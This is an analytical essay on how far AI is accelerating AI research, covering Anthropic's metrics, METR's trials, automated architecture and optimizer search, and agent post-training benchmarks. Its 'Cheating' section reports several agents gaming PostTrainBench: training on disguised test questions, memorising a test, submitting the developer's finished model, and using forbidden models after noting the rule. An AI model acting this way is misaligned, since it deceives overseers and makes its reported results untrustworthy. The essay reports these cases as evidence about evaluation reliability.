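The first of two reasons for caution about the rise to 26% is how Anthropic produced it. The company had its own models rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages and documents. A model may rate Claude too highly, and the records may also be misleading if people write at length about what an agent did but hardly mention how they set up the task. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such measures.

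The other reason would apply even if every rating were correct. The index counts how much work has passed a threshold, and a steady improvement can push a lot of work past it in a short time. If most students in a class are just below the pass mark, a small improvement in their scores will greatly increase the number who pass. Claude was probably already doing large parts of many tasks in February, and it may have needed only a moderate gain in reliability before people could leave it to do most of the job. If the ratings are sound, the jump from under 1% to 26% is a real change in how people work, but it doesn't measure how much the research sped up.

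### What is eight times the code worth?

Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in lines merged per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all staff agreed.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true increase was somewhat lower, since people may not have thought carefully about the question and METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR cited the same research in its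 review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

The poll result and the count of merged lines are closer than they look, because people answered the poll in the first quarter, when engineers were merging 5.8 times as much code. The figure reached eight in the second quarter. The poll also covered only research teams, while the count covers everyone who contributes code.

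Still, code should grow faster than useful output, partly because people start to write code that they would not have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody was going to spend four years on those errors, so Anthropic gained some fixes that were worth having now that they took much less effort, rather than four years of saved work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued similarly that engineers might get less than a twofold boost even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

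Another reason is that someone has to check the code. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. It now has Claude read every proposed change first, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. The same kind of limit kept AlphaEvolve's faster kernel from shortening Gemini's training by much.

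Kwa's note tries to work out how much is left after such effects. It treats a researcher's output as the product of two ingredients, code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 50%, roughly the median guess of the people he asked. If AI helps only with code, the first ingredient grows eightfold and the second stays the same, so output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

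This formula makes a specific assumption about how well code can replace other work. The two could be interchangeable, or more of one could be useless without more of the other. Kwa repeated the calculation over a wide range between those extremes, and the answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91.

It moves so little because each assumption has to fit the eightfold rise in merged code. If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers would have moved time away from coding once it became fast, and AI would have had to make coding about 23 times faster for them to merge eight times as much code. If code is a good replacement, they would have spent more time coding, and a speedup of about five times would have been enough. The larger speedup goes with extra code that is worth less, so the two effects almost cancel out. Under these assumptions, researchers can't need code and other work in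 fixed proportions, because even instant coding would only free the half of their time that they used to spend on it. That would let them do twice as much other work and use twice as much code, not eight times as much.

Kwa then made the model less favorable to AI. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It falls further if Claude also uses more lines than a person to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for this with a figure from the middle of that range reduces the code multiple from eight to about 4.4, and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

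He acknowledges that this conclusion is uncertain. It is his own, others at METR disagree with it, and Claude checked the mathematics but no other human did. His model also relies on researchers dividing their time sensibly, but some may write more code simply because it has become more fun.

The weakest part of Kwa's estimate may be the assumption that researchers used to spend 50% of their time coding. He lists padded code, barely useful code and badly spent time as the things that could bring the uplift below two, but a smaller share of time spent coding could do so too. With his basic formula, eight times the code gives exactly twice the output if that share was a third, and less than twice if it was smaller. On the other hand, he assumes that AI helps only with code, which is surely too pessimistic. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise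 from 2.8 to 3.2.

A company whose researchers each get more than twice as much done may not progress twice as fast, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula, in which an uplift of 2.8 for researchers speeds up research as a whole by only about 1.8 times. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. Kwa wanted companies to collect better data on this, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) later drew on internal evidence that Anthropic let outsiders see.

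### What happened in controlled trials

The surveys and the line counts are both limited because nobody observed the same people working without AI. METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 to address this. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects and predicted how much AI would help with each. For each task, METR then decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers recorded their screens as they worked and reported how long each task took. After the tasks where they could use AI, they also estimated how much time it had saved them.

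The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown is easy to overinterpret, because the projects were more than ten years old on average and had over a million lines of code, which made them hard for the AI tools of the time. Kwa also attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI. People at Anthropic in 2026 had far better tools and far more practice. The mistaken belief is more relevant to them, because it shows that competent people can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hurts. Even if the poll's median answer of four times the output is far off, the real uplift could still be substantial, but we can't tell from the poll alone how large the error is.

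METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

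METR does not trust these numbers, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to join a trial that would make them do half of their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. The trial therefore missed the tasks, and probably the developers, that AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder too.

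There were also problems with the tasks that remained. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken them. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

Researchers have looked for substitutes that don't require anyone to give up AI. In another project, METR (2026) took 5,305 records of work with Claude Code by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time the person had spent. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 times the actual time for one person to 13 times for another. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound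 on the uplift from AI and says the true uplift was probably much lower.

Epoch AI used models in a similar way to estimate how much engineering effort the contributions to Codex would have taken without AI, and it also regards the result as an upper bound. As with Claude's 800 fixes, the engineers would have built less, or something different, without AI, so the time needed to reproduce everything they made is more than the time AI saved them.

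## What did automated design of AI achieve before language-model agents?

Designing a model is a different job from writing the code that runs it, and researchers tried to automate design well before language models could program. The 2017 search programs that Drexler cited were part of this effort. The effort provides the longest record of evidence for the view that AI gains little from building AI, although the early systems were specialized programs, not language models, and could only search for a better network or a better way to train one.

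### Neural architecture search

A network's architecture is its size and layout, which experts in the mid-2010s worked out by trial and error. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, handed some of these choices to a second neural network, the controller. One of their two main tests was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten categories. The method works as follows:

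1. The controller writes out a design one layer at a time. For each layer it picks the height, width and number of the image filters, with four options for each, and decides which earlier layers to connect to it.
2. A program builds the network and trains it from scratch on 45,000 images.
3. The program measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images.
4. That accuracy determines the controller's reward in reinforcement learning.

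Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, each on its own graphics processor. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that this took two weeks. A single processor would have needed about 30 years. The survey credits their paper with starting the modern wave of research on architecture search.

The best network misclassified 3.65% of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The human design that Zoph and Le considered most comparable, a DenseNet, misclassified 3.74%, or nine more images. Another DenseNet in the same table misclassified only 3.46%, but it used a technique for reducing the number of parameters that Zoph and Le had not used.

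People also contributed to that nine-image improvement. The controller's design had an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which increased the network from 7.1 million parameters to 37.4 million and reduced the error rate to 3.65%. A DenseNet, designed by people, had an error rate of 4.10% with 7.0 million parameters, which was better than the controller's design at about the same size.

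The controller did better on text. It designed a recurrent cell, the part that language models of the time used to carry information from one word to the next. On a small standard collection of text, the new cell reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. But by 2019 people had used better training methods to get the LSTM, an older cell designed by hand, down to 57.3. Researchers then replaced recurrent cells in language models with the transformer, which people had invented in 2017. The transformer was the biggest advance in network design of those years, when automated search was producing variations on existing designs.

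### How well does random search do?

The controller could choose only among options that people had given it. If nearly all the options are good, a program that picks at random will do well too. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested this with the options used by DARTS, a later search method that needed far less computing. They sampled designs at random from the same set of possible designs, called the search space. They trained one shared set of weights (the network's adjustable numbers) and used it to score thousands of designs, rather than training each one from scratch. They then trained only the most promising designs in full.

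Random search reached an average error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10. The published figure for DARTS was 2.76%, and Li and Talwalkar got 2.78% when they ran it. Random search's results varied, averaging 2.92% over six runs, but they were still much closer to DARTS than people had thought. An earlier comparison, which tried only 24 random designs, had put random search at 3.29%.

This suggests that much of the search's apparent skill came from the people who had chosen the search space and the training settings. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) likewise note in *AutoML-Zero* that researchers had built these spaces to be dense with good solutions. Zoph and Le's controller may still have contributed something, since their search space was different and, in their own comparison on text, the controller found better designs than random search did.

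Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods at leading conferences. None came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, which makes it hard to put much weight on differences of a tenth of a percentage point.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from arithmetic

AutoML-Zero was an attempt to remove the parts built by experts. It searched for a whole learning algorithm, written as a short program with three sections: one to set up the memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the right answer. The sections began empty, and the search could fill them from a set of 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Real and colleagues left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

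The search imitated evolution. It repeatedly picked the best program from a small random group, copied it with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. The main experiments used 10,000 processes, each on an ordinary processor core that could test thousands of programs a second. Runs generally lasted five days.

Random search was no longer enough, because even for fitting a simple linear relationship, only about one random program in 10 million was acceptable. An evolutionary search rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each weight in a network should change. The researchers had made this easier by using data that other neural networks had labeled and by supplying only the kinds of operations that such networks need.

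They then removed most of that help and had the search find programs for telling two kinds of CIFAR-10 image apart. The best program classified 84.06% of the images correctly, compared with 82.22% for a simple two-layer neural network that the researchers had tuned with the same amount of computing. It added noise to the images, rescaled its corrections and combined the weights from all stages of training, all of which resemble techniques that people already used. At least one other technique was less familiar. With ten categories, 24 of 30 searches produced programs that set the size of their corrections from the average of their own weights. The researchers didn't know why this helped.

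Recovering so much of the field from basic arithmetic is impressive, and I think it shows some creativity, but it didn't produce a better model. The search space could not express convolution, the operation Zoph and Le's image networks were built on, so the evolved program was compared with a much weaker kind of network.

### A neural network that trains other networks

Other researchers worked on the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how much to change each weight. A better optimizer could improve the training of almost any model. Most developers used Adam or one of its variants, which people had designed by hand and usually need some tuning for each new task.

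In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network that takes in information about the errors of the model being trained and outputs a change for each weight. They had VeLO train a huge variety of small models from start to finish, then adjusted it so that those models would end with lower loss. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for a month.

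The researchers tested VeLO on 83 tasks, each small enough for one chip to finish within an hour. On about half of them, Adam needed more than four times as many training steps to match VeLO's result, even after they tuned Adam's step size. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 settings of a standard optimizer. These gains are significant, but VeLO takes more computing per step and needs about twice as much memory as Adam.

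VeLO generally fell behind well-tuned optimizers on models above about 500 million parameters. On an 8-billion-parameter language model, the size of the smallest Llama 3, training was unstable and VeLO did worse than an ordinary, untuned optimizer. It also became unreliable in runs of more than 200,000 steps. Metz and colleagues attribute such failures to tasks very unlike the ones VeLO was trained on. Few of those training tasks involved models with more than about 25 million parameters.

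VeLO's main selling point was that it needs no tuning. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an outside evaluation, points out that users still have to tell VeLO in advance how many steps the training will take. Developers often decide to extend a run, but when Metz and colleagues did so with VeLO, the model tended to get slowly worse.

### Lion

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) kept the optimizer as a few lines of readable code and searched for a better version. They used evolution, as in AutoML-Zero, but started from AdamW, a variant of Adam. The search could add, delete or alter statements using 45 mathematical functions. It scored each program by using it to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip.

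A program can do well on a 20-minute test and badly in a real training run, which may be more than 10,000 times as large. In some searches, test scores kept rising while performance on a task about 500 times larger got worse. Chen and colleagues therefore tried promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, then 100 times larger, and kept only those that still beat the standard optimizer. The search used about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of what VeLO's training used, ignoring differences between chip generations.

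The resulting program still contained steps that made no difference to the results, including an arcsine. Researchers removed these and rewrote the rest by hand to produce Lion. Lion uses past and present error signals only to decide whether each weight should go up or down. It then moves every weight by the same amount, apart from a standard correction that shrinks large weights. It needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running record for each weight instead of two. People had already designed optimizers based on the same idea, but with a different rule for combining the signals.

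Lion did best on images. A vision network trained with it matched a larger one trained with AdamW while using a fifth to a third of the pretraining compute, depending on the test. Lion also looked promising for language models at first, reaching the same perplexity as AdamW up to twice as fast on two small text datasets.

That advantage disappeared at a larger scale. Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, another standard optimizer. The models trained with Lion did score slightly higher on language tasks, for example averaging 61.7 against 61.3 across 21 tests of understanding. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, cautions more generally that optimizers found on small tasks need careful testing at several sizes before anyone relies on them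 for a full training run.

Lion got further into practical use than the other systems here. Google adopted it for the model that predicts whether people will click on its search ads. That model is important, but it isn't a language model and doesn't help design the next optimizer. AutoML-Zero's programs were too simple for training large models, VeLO was too unreliable at that size, and Zoph and Le's recurrent cell belonged to a kind of language model that developers soon abandoned.

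Thickstun's phrase "minor improvements" fairly describes what automated design achieved for large language models. It is less fair for vision, where cutting pretraining compute by a factor of three to five is a substantial gain.

### Why the improvements did not build on each other

In all these projects, people decided what the search could change and how to score the results, and the search found something that scored better. But a better product doesn't necessarily improve the search. A network that recognizes cats slightly more accurately still can't design networks. Zoph and Le's controller did learn to propose better designs, but it learned from rewards and didn't use the networks it had designed to propose new ones. Chen and colleagues restarted their search from the best program so far, which gave it a better starting point, but it still made changes at random.

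The search methods improved greatly because people worked on them. Real and colleagues note that the number of graphics processors needed for comparable architecture searches fell from hundreds to one within two years.

VeLO is a neural network that trains neural networks, so in principle it could train its own replacement. Metz and colleagues tried this to speed up their own research, and they compared the idea to a compiler that compiles its own code. They had VeLO train a fresh copy of itself using about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, but training became unstable after about 500 steps. VeLO successfully trained an older type of learned optimizer, which kept improving. The researchers still concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach", because training an optimizer was too unlike the tasks VeLO had learned from.

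Such a loop can work in a narrow setting. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its opponent improved as it did, and within days it had made progress that would have taken a person a lifetime. This worked because a game of Go takes little computation and the rules determine who won. The real test of a training method, by contrast, is a large and expensive run, and the small tests that researchers used instead were sometimes misleading.

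Since 2025, language models have increasingly taken over proposing changes, as in AlphaEvolve. *OPTScientist* (2026) uses several agents working together to design optimizers for pretraining transformers. Earlier searches that allowed unrestricted code often produced programs that failed to run, while those with a narrow set of options found only variants of what people already knew. To avoid both problems, the agents write optimizers in a special programming language that rules out many invalid programs but still allows quite different mechanisms.

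People still design that language, as they did in earlier work. But a better optimizer for transformers could help train the language models that propose the next optimizer, much as AlphaEvolve and Gemini can improve each other. The searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion had no such feedback, because they relied on random changes to programs, which better models would not improve.

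## How much do AI agents improve the models they train?

An agent can read the results of its last experiment, work out what went wrong and choose the next one accordingly, rather than changing a program at random. In March 2026 Karpathy published an experiment with such an agent, which he called autoresearch. The Associated Press reporters attributed this kind of experiment to him without naming autoresearch, which is the best-documented example.

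### Two days of tuning

Karpathy gave an agent the program that trains a small version of nanochat, his ChatGPT clone, with written instructions on what to aim for and what to leave alone. The agent then repeated four steps:

1. It edited the training program, which was a single file.
2. It ran the program for five minutes to train a model with 12 layers.
3. It measured validation loss, the model's prediction error on text held back from training.
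4. If the loss was lower than before, it kept the change and built on it. Otherwise it undid the change.

Because of the time limit, a change that helped the model learn more from each word but slowed the program down was useful only if the gain outweighed the slowdown within five minutes. The limit also favored changes that help early in training, and those might do nothing for a longer run.

In about two days, the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, each of which made very little difference. According to Blockchain News, an early run of 110 changes over 12 hours lowered the loss from 0.862 to 0.858, about half a percent.

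Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a 24-layer model and timed how long it took to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The project keeps a public leaderboard for this "time to GPT-2", measured on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. The time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Several of the changes corrected Karpathy's oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions two. He had left a multiplier out of attention, the operation that lets a model draw on earlier words. He had also left one group of weights without regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. The agent also found better settings for how long past error signals influence the optimizer, AdamW, and a better schedule for shrinking large weights during training.

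This improvement is arguably minor. The agent saved 13 minutes by fixing mistakes and adjusting settings, and nothing it found changes how language models work. Karpathy had saved far more in the preceding five weeks, when he cut the time from about three hours to two with lower-precision arithmetic and a new dataset from Nvidia.

One reason to call the result notable is that Karpathy, an expert, thought he had already tuned the program well. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) also points out that the gains from the 20 changes added up and that the changes still worked on the larger model. Neither is guaranteed. Some older searches for optimizers found tricks that did well in small tests but badly in larger ones.

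Training GPT-2 took 168 hours and about $43,000 in 2019. In January 2026 Karpathy could train a slightly better model in 3.04 hours for about $73. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, he calculated that the cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a further 11% cut would take about six and a half weeks. The agent made that small gain in two days, on a program that someone had just finished tuning.

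Karpathy planned a second round with several agents working together. Apidog, a software vendor, reports that later changes from autoresearch cut the time to 1.65 hours, 18% below the original 2.02. The agent had improved two parts of the network, one that mixes in information from the preceding word and one that subtracts some of the middle layers' output later. If the vendor's figure is right, the later changes cut the time by another 8%, so the gains continued after the first attempt.

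### Has this been going on for years?

Autoresearch was six months old when the Associated Press article appeared. Karpathy had been tuning models by hand for well over a decade, and he was surprised by how well the agent did. His surprise suggests that he had only recently started giving this job to agents.

Other researchers started earlier. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from 2024: the AI Scientist, a system that carries out research and writes it up as a paper, and MLAgentBench, a set of 13 tasks in which agents develop or improve models. It also cites a 2025 test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Even with hints, the best agents recovered only 46% of the speedup people had achieved. So by September 2026, researchers had been trying this with language-model agents for about two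 years, and the early results were modest.

The claim that AI has been improving AI "for years" fits better if it includes automated design in general. Some critics told Karpathy that he had merely rediscovered AutoML, the family of methods that includes neural architecture search. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that Karpathy replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

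He is right about the method, but the critics have a point about the results, because optimizer settings and regularization are what AutoML has long adjusted. Li and Talwalkar's work on random search suggests comparing the agent with a random search that adjusts the same settings and also gets 700 trials. If the random search did nearly as well, the agent's reading and reasoning would have contributed little.

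Autoresearch is also only one experiment. METR (2026) treats it as an anecdote about what agents can do and prefers public contests such as the speedrun, where agents and people work on the same problem and anyone can compare their progress over time.

### Ten hours on one processor

Post-training is harder to automate in this way. In pretraining, a researcher can compare the loss after five minutes with the loss from the previous attempt. The stages of post-training minimize different quantities, so the researcher usually has to finish training a model and have it answer test questions to find out whether a change helped, which can take hours.

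Rank and colleagues tested whether AI agents could train small pretrained models to score higher on a given test. They gave each agent a model, a test, internet access and ten hours with one H100 processor, but no training data or starter code. They used four models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests, which covered competition mathematics, school arithmetic, graduate-level science, programming, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correct commands for other software). Each agent trained every model separately for each test.

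The models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The same models averaged 7.5% before any post-training, and the versions their developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%.

This comparison is unequal in two ways. Developers typically spend thousands of processor-hours on post-training and have expert teams who can run many trials first, whereas the agents had ten processor-hours. But the developers wanted a model that could do everything reasonably well, while each agent could focus on one test, even if the model got worse at everything else. Specializing sometimes let an agent beat the developers on that test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma model to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

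Even the rise from 7.5% to 23.2% is less impressive than it looks. A model that has only been pretrained often gives the right answer in the wrong format and gets no credit. Rank and colleagues raised the average to 18.1% without any training by using a different prompt with a few examples. The best agent's result was therefore about five points higher than prompting alone achieved.

The separate test scores fit this explanation. The average gives the most weight to tests on which the developers' own post-training had added the fewest points:

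weight ∝ 1 / (developers' score − untrained score)

With these weights, about a third of Opus 4.6's gain came from function calling, where the score rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. Another quarter came from the science questions, where the score rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, about what guessing would get. On competition mathematics, where format helps much less, the score rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%, compared with 29.2% for the developers' versions.

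More time might not have closed the gap, because many agents didn't use the time they had. Some stopped after two or three hours. Opus 4.5 made little progress after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often stopped before ten. Most agents also stuck to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning.

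One of Opus 4.5's runs illustrates the work. The agent had to improve Gemma's programming, so it found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove test questions and started training on about 200,000 examples. Nearly six hours later, training hit a time limit when it was less than half finished. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file that stopped the model from loading and trained again. It finished after 9 hours and 20 minutes, having raised Gemma's score from zero to 37.3% and used $4.62 worth of the language model's time. A person new to post-training might have made the same mistake, but an experienced one would probably have checked how long the first training run would take.

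### Cheating

The agents were not allowed to train on the test questions, swap in another model or use the testing software's access to OpenAI's models for anything but testing. Rank and colleagues had a language model check each run for contaminated data and forbidden models, and it flagged contamination 23 times across five agents.

Opus 4.6 had the best score but also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it copied programming questions from the test and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. MiniMax M2.5 loaded the entire science test and repeated it ten times so the model would memorize it. Kimi K2.5 failed several times to train its model and then submitted the developer's finished version.

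About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to write training data. After more than four hours of failed attempts, it used them anyway. The researchers think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

Runs that the judge flagged for cheating received the untrained model's score, so Opus 4.6's 23.2% includes a penalty for the cheating that the judge caught, but it may also include gains from cheating that the judge missed. This limits how much research a company can hand to agents in practice, because it can't tell whether its model has improved if it can't trust the score.

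### Better tools and broader goals

If agents fail because they manage the work badly, better tools should help. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the procedures that experienced engineers follow, as a set of tools and rules. The agent must check how the test formats its questions before it prepares data, and do a small trial run before a large one. After each attempt, it reads 15 random answers, decides whether the failures come from the data, the training or the way the model is run, and writes up the result before it plans the next attempt.

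With these tools, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 12.13 to 19.58 on PostTrainBench, and one using GPT-5.4 went from 23.21 to 26.94. The GPT-5.4 gain is harder to trust because Rank and colleagues had measured the same agent at 20.2 without the tools. The two measurements without the tools differ by about 3.0 points, almost as much as the 3.7 points the tools added, although they were made on different processors.

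Yu and colleagues also removed one group of tools at a time, using GPT-5.4 and a single 4-billion-parameter model. The score was 32.6 with all the tools and 26.7 with none. It fell to 24.1 without the tools for planning and keeping records, and to 20.2 without those for training. An incomplete set could therefore be worse than none, perhaps because the remaining tools relied on the missing ones. Without the evaluation tools, the agent's commands for running tests failed 22.8% of the time instead of 7.6%. Much of what held these agents back was ordinary engineering trouble. The tools that reduced it contain human expertise, so the agent is not responsible for all of the improvement.

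PostTrainBench lets an agent concentrate on one test, but developers need a model that improves at many things without getting worse at others. In October, *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could train such a model. The agents searched a public library for training data in mathematics, programming, finance, medicine and science. In each of five rounds, they chose the data and a few settings, trained the model and saw its scores. The researchers fixed the training method and allowed at most 40,000 examples a round. They then tested the models on questions the agents had never seen.

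The changes were small. For each agent, the researchers took the model from the round with the best visible score and averaged the change over five subjects and three starting models:

| Agent system | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | +2.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.6 |
| CheetahClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.3 |

Scores tended to improve in medicine and programming but usually got worse in mathematics. The largest gain was in medicine, where one model's score rose from 23.65% to 38.46%, partly because it learned the answer format, ending each answer with the letter of the option it chose.

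Continuing for longer sometimes undid the progress. In 24 of the 45 combinations of agent, model and subject, the score fell after the round with the best visible results. For example, Claude Code's best version of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged 1.7 points above the starting model, but its last version was 0.7 points below. An engineer would keep the best version, so the losses aren't permanent. But they show that these agents could not reliably build one improvement on another, as repeated self-improvement would require.

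The software around the language model made a large difference here too. Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in all three systems, and the average gain was 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw. These results come from one run each, so the order could easily change, but it is risky to treat any of these scores as a measure of the language model alone.

### With more time and computing

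The most successful attempt so far also dates from October 2026 and used the same small model, Qwen3-4B. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a team of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents 32 processors for 104 hours. The agents could choose data and write their own training methods, and they had to produce one model that did well at mathematics, logic, programming, general knowledge, following instructions and multi-step tasks. They could not get help from a stronger model, and people gave them no research advice.

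The agents could see their results on one set of six tests. They didn't know about a second set, which measured the same abilities with different questions.

| Model | Tests the agents could see | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' version | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's standard version | 66.5 | 47.9 |
| Alibaba's best reasoning version | 80.5 | 63.0 |

The agents matched the standard version to within a point, which is well within the margin of error. The result on the hidden tests matters more because it shows that the agents had not just found ways to score well on the tests they could see.

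The agents began with supervised fine-tuning, after which the best of the final model's predecessors scored 49.7. One agent then noticed that this model often got stuck repeating itself when it always chose the most likely next word, as most of the tests required. Reinforcement learning had not fixed the problem, because the practice answers were generated with some randomness and so rarely looped. The agent generated about a quarter of them without randomness. Answers that looped now earned no reward, and the model learned to avoid them. The number of loops on a small set of questions fell from 86 to 18. After the agent had also rebuilt the practice problems, the overall score rose to 57.3. The other agents copied the idea within six hours.

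Later gains came from averaging the weights of models that different agents had trained, and from having the model answer practice problems several times and learn from its shortest correct answers. These are all known methods, but the agents chose how to combine them and fixed what went wrong.

Alibaba's standard version is from July 2025, so the agents caught up with a small model that was more than a year old. They remained well behind the reasoning version from the same month. Their version is better than the standard one at multi-step tasks but worse at mathematics and logic. Without the multi-step tasks, it would have trailed by about four points on both sets under the scoring rules the agents worked with.

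The agents also depended on other people's work. Zhou and colleagues supplied starter code that raised the first set of scores from about 16 to 36 without any research. The largest source of training data was a public collection of worked solutions from a stronger model, so the new model indirectly learned from that one. This was also a single campaign, and the agents shared so much that their four submissions don't count as four independent successes.

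Still, this is hard to call a minor improvement. On the hidden tests, the same starter code, used without research, closed 30% of the gap between the untrained model and Alibaba's standard version. The agents closed 97% of it under the same rules, and all of it when the researchers allowed longer answers. The campaign used about 3,100 processor-hours, roughly 300 times as many as one PostTrainBench run. It cost about $11,800, of which less than a tenth paid for the agents and almost all the rest paid for computing to train and test models.

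The gains slowed sharply. The team reached about 60 on the visible tests after spending $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000. All four agents chose the same main source of data in the first hour, and the few alternatives they tried later did worse. By the end they were mostly mixing and refining close variants of the same data.

### Why a faster small program is not a faster training run

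The largest figure in this area comes from a test Anthropic runs on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

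That is a huge improvement in eleven months, and good evidence against the idea that AI can improve AI by only a few percent. But Anthropic has not made its large training runs 52 times as fast, and there are several reasons not to expect such a speedup.

The speedup depends on how slow the code was to begin with. A program that a person can make four times as fast in a working day had not been tuned very hard. Engineers have spent years on the software behind the largest training runs, so it has much less waste left to remove. Autoresearch saved 11% on a program that Karpathy had tuned. When Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, applied the same approach to Liquid, the company's 20-year-old software for building web pages, about 120 experiments made it 53% faster (Willison, 2026). The differences between these figures probably have as much to do with the programs as with the agents.

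A large run also spends time on work that a small one barely needs, such as moving data between thousands of processors and recovering when some of them fail. If an agent made half of a run 52 times as fast and left the other half alone, the whole run would be less than twice as fast. The same limit applied to AlphaEvolve's faster kernel.

Experiments are also far more expensive at full size. An agent can try hundreds of changes when each takes five minutes, but no company can afford hundreds of full training runs, so it has to test ideas on small models and hope they still work on large ones. Karpathy acknowledges that tuning is "a lot more complex at scale", partly because a leading laboratory's code is far longer than his 630 lines. He expects laboratories to have groups of agents tune small models and then try the best ideas on larger and larger ones. The search that produced Lion also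 tested its best candidates on larger models, but Lion's gains still did not fully carry over to large language models.

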